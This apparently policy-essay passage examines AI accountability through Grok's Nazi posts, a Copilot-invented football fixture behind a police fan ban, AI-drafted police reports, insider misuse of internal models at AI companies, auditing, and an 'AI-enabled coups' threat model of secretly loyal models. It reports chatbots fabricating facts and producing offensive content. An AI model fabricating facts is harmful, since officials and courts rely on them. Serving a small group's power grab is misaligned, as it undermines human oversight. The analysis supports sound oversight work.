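In July, Grok posted Nazi references, and this time its developers blamed software. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them as saying an update to "an upstream code path" had changed Grok's behavior. But people at xAI wrote and released that update. The reviews xAI promised in May covered changes to the prompt, so they may not have applied to this code.

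### The football match that never happened

A chatbot error at West Midlands Police, in central England, was much less dramatic, but the public knows far more about it. In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council, acting mainly on police advice, barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. A police report to the group then cited the club's last match in Britain as one against West Ham in November 2023, which never took place.

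The chief constable explained in a letter to members of Parliament how the error got into the report (Guildford, 2026). On September 5 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the commander planning the operation, who put it in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers on September 17, and it appeared in the report dated October 23. Apparently nobody checked it against a list of fixtures during those nearly seven weeks. West Ham did play on the date in question, but against the Greek club Olympiacos.

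Guildford told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on December 1 and January 6 that AI wasn't the source. He says he learned about the Copilot search on January 9. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he didn't mislead the committee on purpose, but finds that others in the force knew by January 6 and that he showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, which would make this both unapproved use and careless reliance. Guildford retired in January (Al-Monitor, 2026). If the force had kept a log of its staff's Copilot use, it could have answered the committee's question quickly.

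Copilot didn't cause the ban by itself. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies in the police report and traces only the West Ham match to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but Dutch police said one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the Amsterdam claims had also started with a Copilot query.

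The safety group decided on the ban a week before it received the report, after oral briefings in which Cooke found few of these errors. However, in a letter dated October 10, police had already given the group's chair questionable claims, some from an AI search. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias shaped the advice. Officers expected trouble from Maccabi fans and gave too little scrutiny to information that fitted this view. Detectives who are confident in a face match make a similar mistake.

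The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, told five people in August that it was investigating their conduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer allegedly failed to ensure the report was accurate, and Guildford allegedly failed to scrutinize it properly. All three could face findings of gross misconduct, while two other officers face less serious allegations. The IOPC has made no findings yet, and it can still investigate Guildford despite his retirement.

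As far as the public can tell, this approach is fairer than xAI's because it covers what each person should have checked, from the employee who ran the search to the chief who answered for the force.

The force has stopped using Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The pause may do little, since the original search was apparently unauthorized and staff can easily use other chatbots. Training staff to look up the original source would help more, because it would work for any chatbot.

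### Police reports drafted by AI

A police report is often the only official account of an incident, and prosecutors and judges rely on it when they decide on charges, bail and plea deals. Some departments now have AI write the first draft. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) explains that a model turns an officer's body camera audio into a narrative, and the officer fills in some blanks, edits it and submits it as their own.

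In November 2025 a federal judge, Sara Ellis, described body camera video in which a US immigration agent in the Chicago area gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write a use-of-force report. She wrote that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", some of which didn't match the video. Courts judge the use of force largely by what the officer perceived at the time, which ChatGPT couldn't get from a brief description and some images, so anything it added was guesswork. The criminologist Ian Adams, quoted in the Associated Press article *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025), says that few departments have policies on the matter, and that those that do often forbid AI in reports that justify force.

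When a police report is false, a reviewer needs the AI's first draft to work out who was at fault. Suppose the report says that a suspect reached for his waistband. If the sentence was in the AI's draft and the audio doesn't support it, the software made the error and the officer failed to correct it. If the officer added the sentence, the claim is his and may be a lie. Without the draft, he can tell a court that the AI wrote it, and nobody can prove otherwise.

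EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One, a widely used report-writing product from Axon, didn't keep the original draft. Axon designed it that way partly to spare customers the trouble of disclosing drafts to defense lawyers. The concern is legitimate, since every extra document gives the defense something to question and officers have never had to save each version of a report they typed. But unlike an officer's own earlier draft, an AI draft comes from a source other than the witness, and the court knows nothing about that source.

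A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose AI use in a report, keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself, and record which officer used the software and which footage it worked from. With those records, a reviewer can compare the footage, the draft and the final version.

### Misuse inside AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies can use models stronger than anything the public has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic then withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, without the usual safety filters. An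 employee with access to one could use it to plan a cyberattack. The employee could also steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tamper with the training of the next one.

California and New York require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks regularly. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Delaney and colleagues propose what the reports should contain, with separate sections for models that misbehave and for employees who do. On employees, a company would report:

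- how many people have each kind of access, including access to weights and to versions with fewer safety filters;
- whether it logs every interaction with internal models and checks the logs for unusual patterns;
- whether sensitive operations need approval from several people, and what limits there are on the volume of use;
- how it vets staff, how many it has flagged as possible risks, and what happened after any breach.

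Companies only have to answer these questions, so a company could comply by admitting that it does little. Delaney and colleagues want this section to go to regulators in confidence, because describing the monitoring would help employees evade it. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to read the section and understand it.

Current practice is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report acknowledged that its security standard at the time could not stop "sophisticated insiders", such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Neither statement shows how often anyone reads the logs. Delaney and colleagues say their proposals on insiders go further than what companies now do, and they consider this a safety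 gap.

Outside auditors could check what companies say about themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits should cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, not only the products it sells. They describe four levels of assurance. The best audits today reach the first, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends the second level, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

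Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, and on December 3 his AI task force agreed on deadlines with them. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for internal controls are due in January (by the 31st, according to Reuters), and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions January dates for board reviews.

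The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and carries no penalty for missing a date. A company could also hire an auditor in under four weeks without giving it access to the logs. "Model safety" does not necessarily cover employees, so an auditor could test a model thoroughly without asking who inside the company had used the version without filters. The January standards will show whether the companies interpret "internal controls" as covering their own staff.

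### Could a few insiders gain power?

The most serious worry about insiders is that a small group could use a company's strongest models to take power over the company or even a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people seizing power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. A few insiders with sole access to the best models could use them for hacking, planning and propaganda. They could also secretly train a model to be loyal to them before the army or the government adopted it.

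There are good reasons to doubt this could happen soon. Several companies have models of similar strength, so one group's advantage may last only months, and the other companies' models could help defend against that group. Controlling a country takes police, courts and people on the ground, and software doesn't yet replace most of them. A large project would also use a lot of computing power, which colleagues might notice.

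Some remedies could make the problem worse. Giving fewer people access to the best models reduces the risk of theft, but it also concentrates control over them. More people could keep access if several of them, including some outside the company's leadership, could see how everyone else used the models.

The counterarguments apply more strongly to the risk of a country being taken over than to the risk of smaller abuses, such as hacking a rival or slanting a chatbot's political answers before an election. The Grok prompt change in May, for example, didn't require a conspiracy. The argument about competitors also weakens if companies keep their best models for internal use, because outsiders would no longer know how far ahead those models were.

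Leaders are harder to guard against than junior employees because they usually control the monitoring. The same problem arises in policing when a chief who uses the department's cameras to track his ex-girlfriend also administers them. At an AI company, alerts about executives would have to go to the board or an outside body, and an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss offers little protection.

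### Which lessons from policing carry over

Named accounts and the rule that evidence must be independent work in much the same way for any tool. Asking a second chatbot about the West Ham match would have been a poor check, because models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. A fixture list would have settled it. As in Dallas, giving staff an approved tool with logs and some training probably also helps.

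Requiring a case number for each use works badly with chatbots. A detective can tie a license plate search to a burglary, but much of what people do with a chatbot, such as rewriting an email, belongs to no case. Requiring a number for everything would fill the log with entries marked "other". It makes more sense to ask for a reason when the chatbot is about to open a sensitive database, because that step resembles a plate search.

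Punishment is also a weaker protection at AI companies. A police department that notices an officer's fifth private search can prevent the next hundred, but someone who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and the company can't get the copy back. An employee working for a foreign government won't worry much about being fired. A second person therefore has to approve before anyone copies weights, removes safety filters or changes a public chatbot's instructions. This should be practical for an AI company, because very few of its employees need to do any of these things on a given day.
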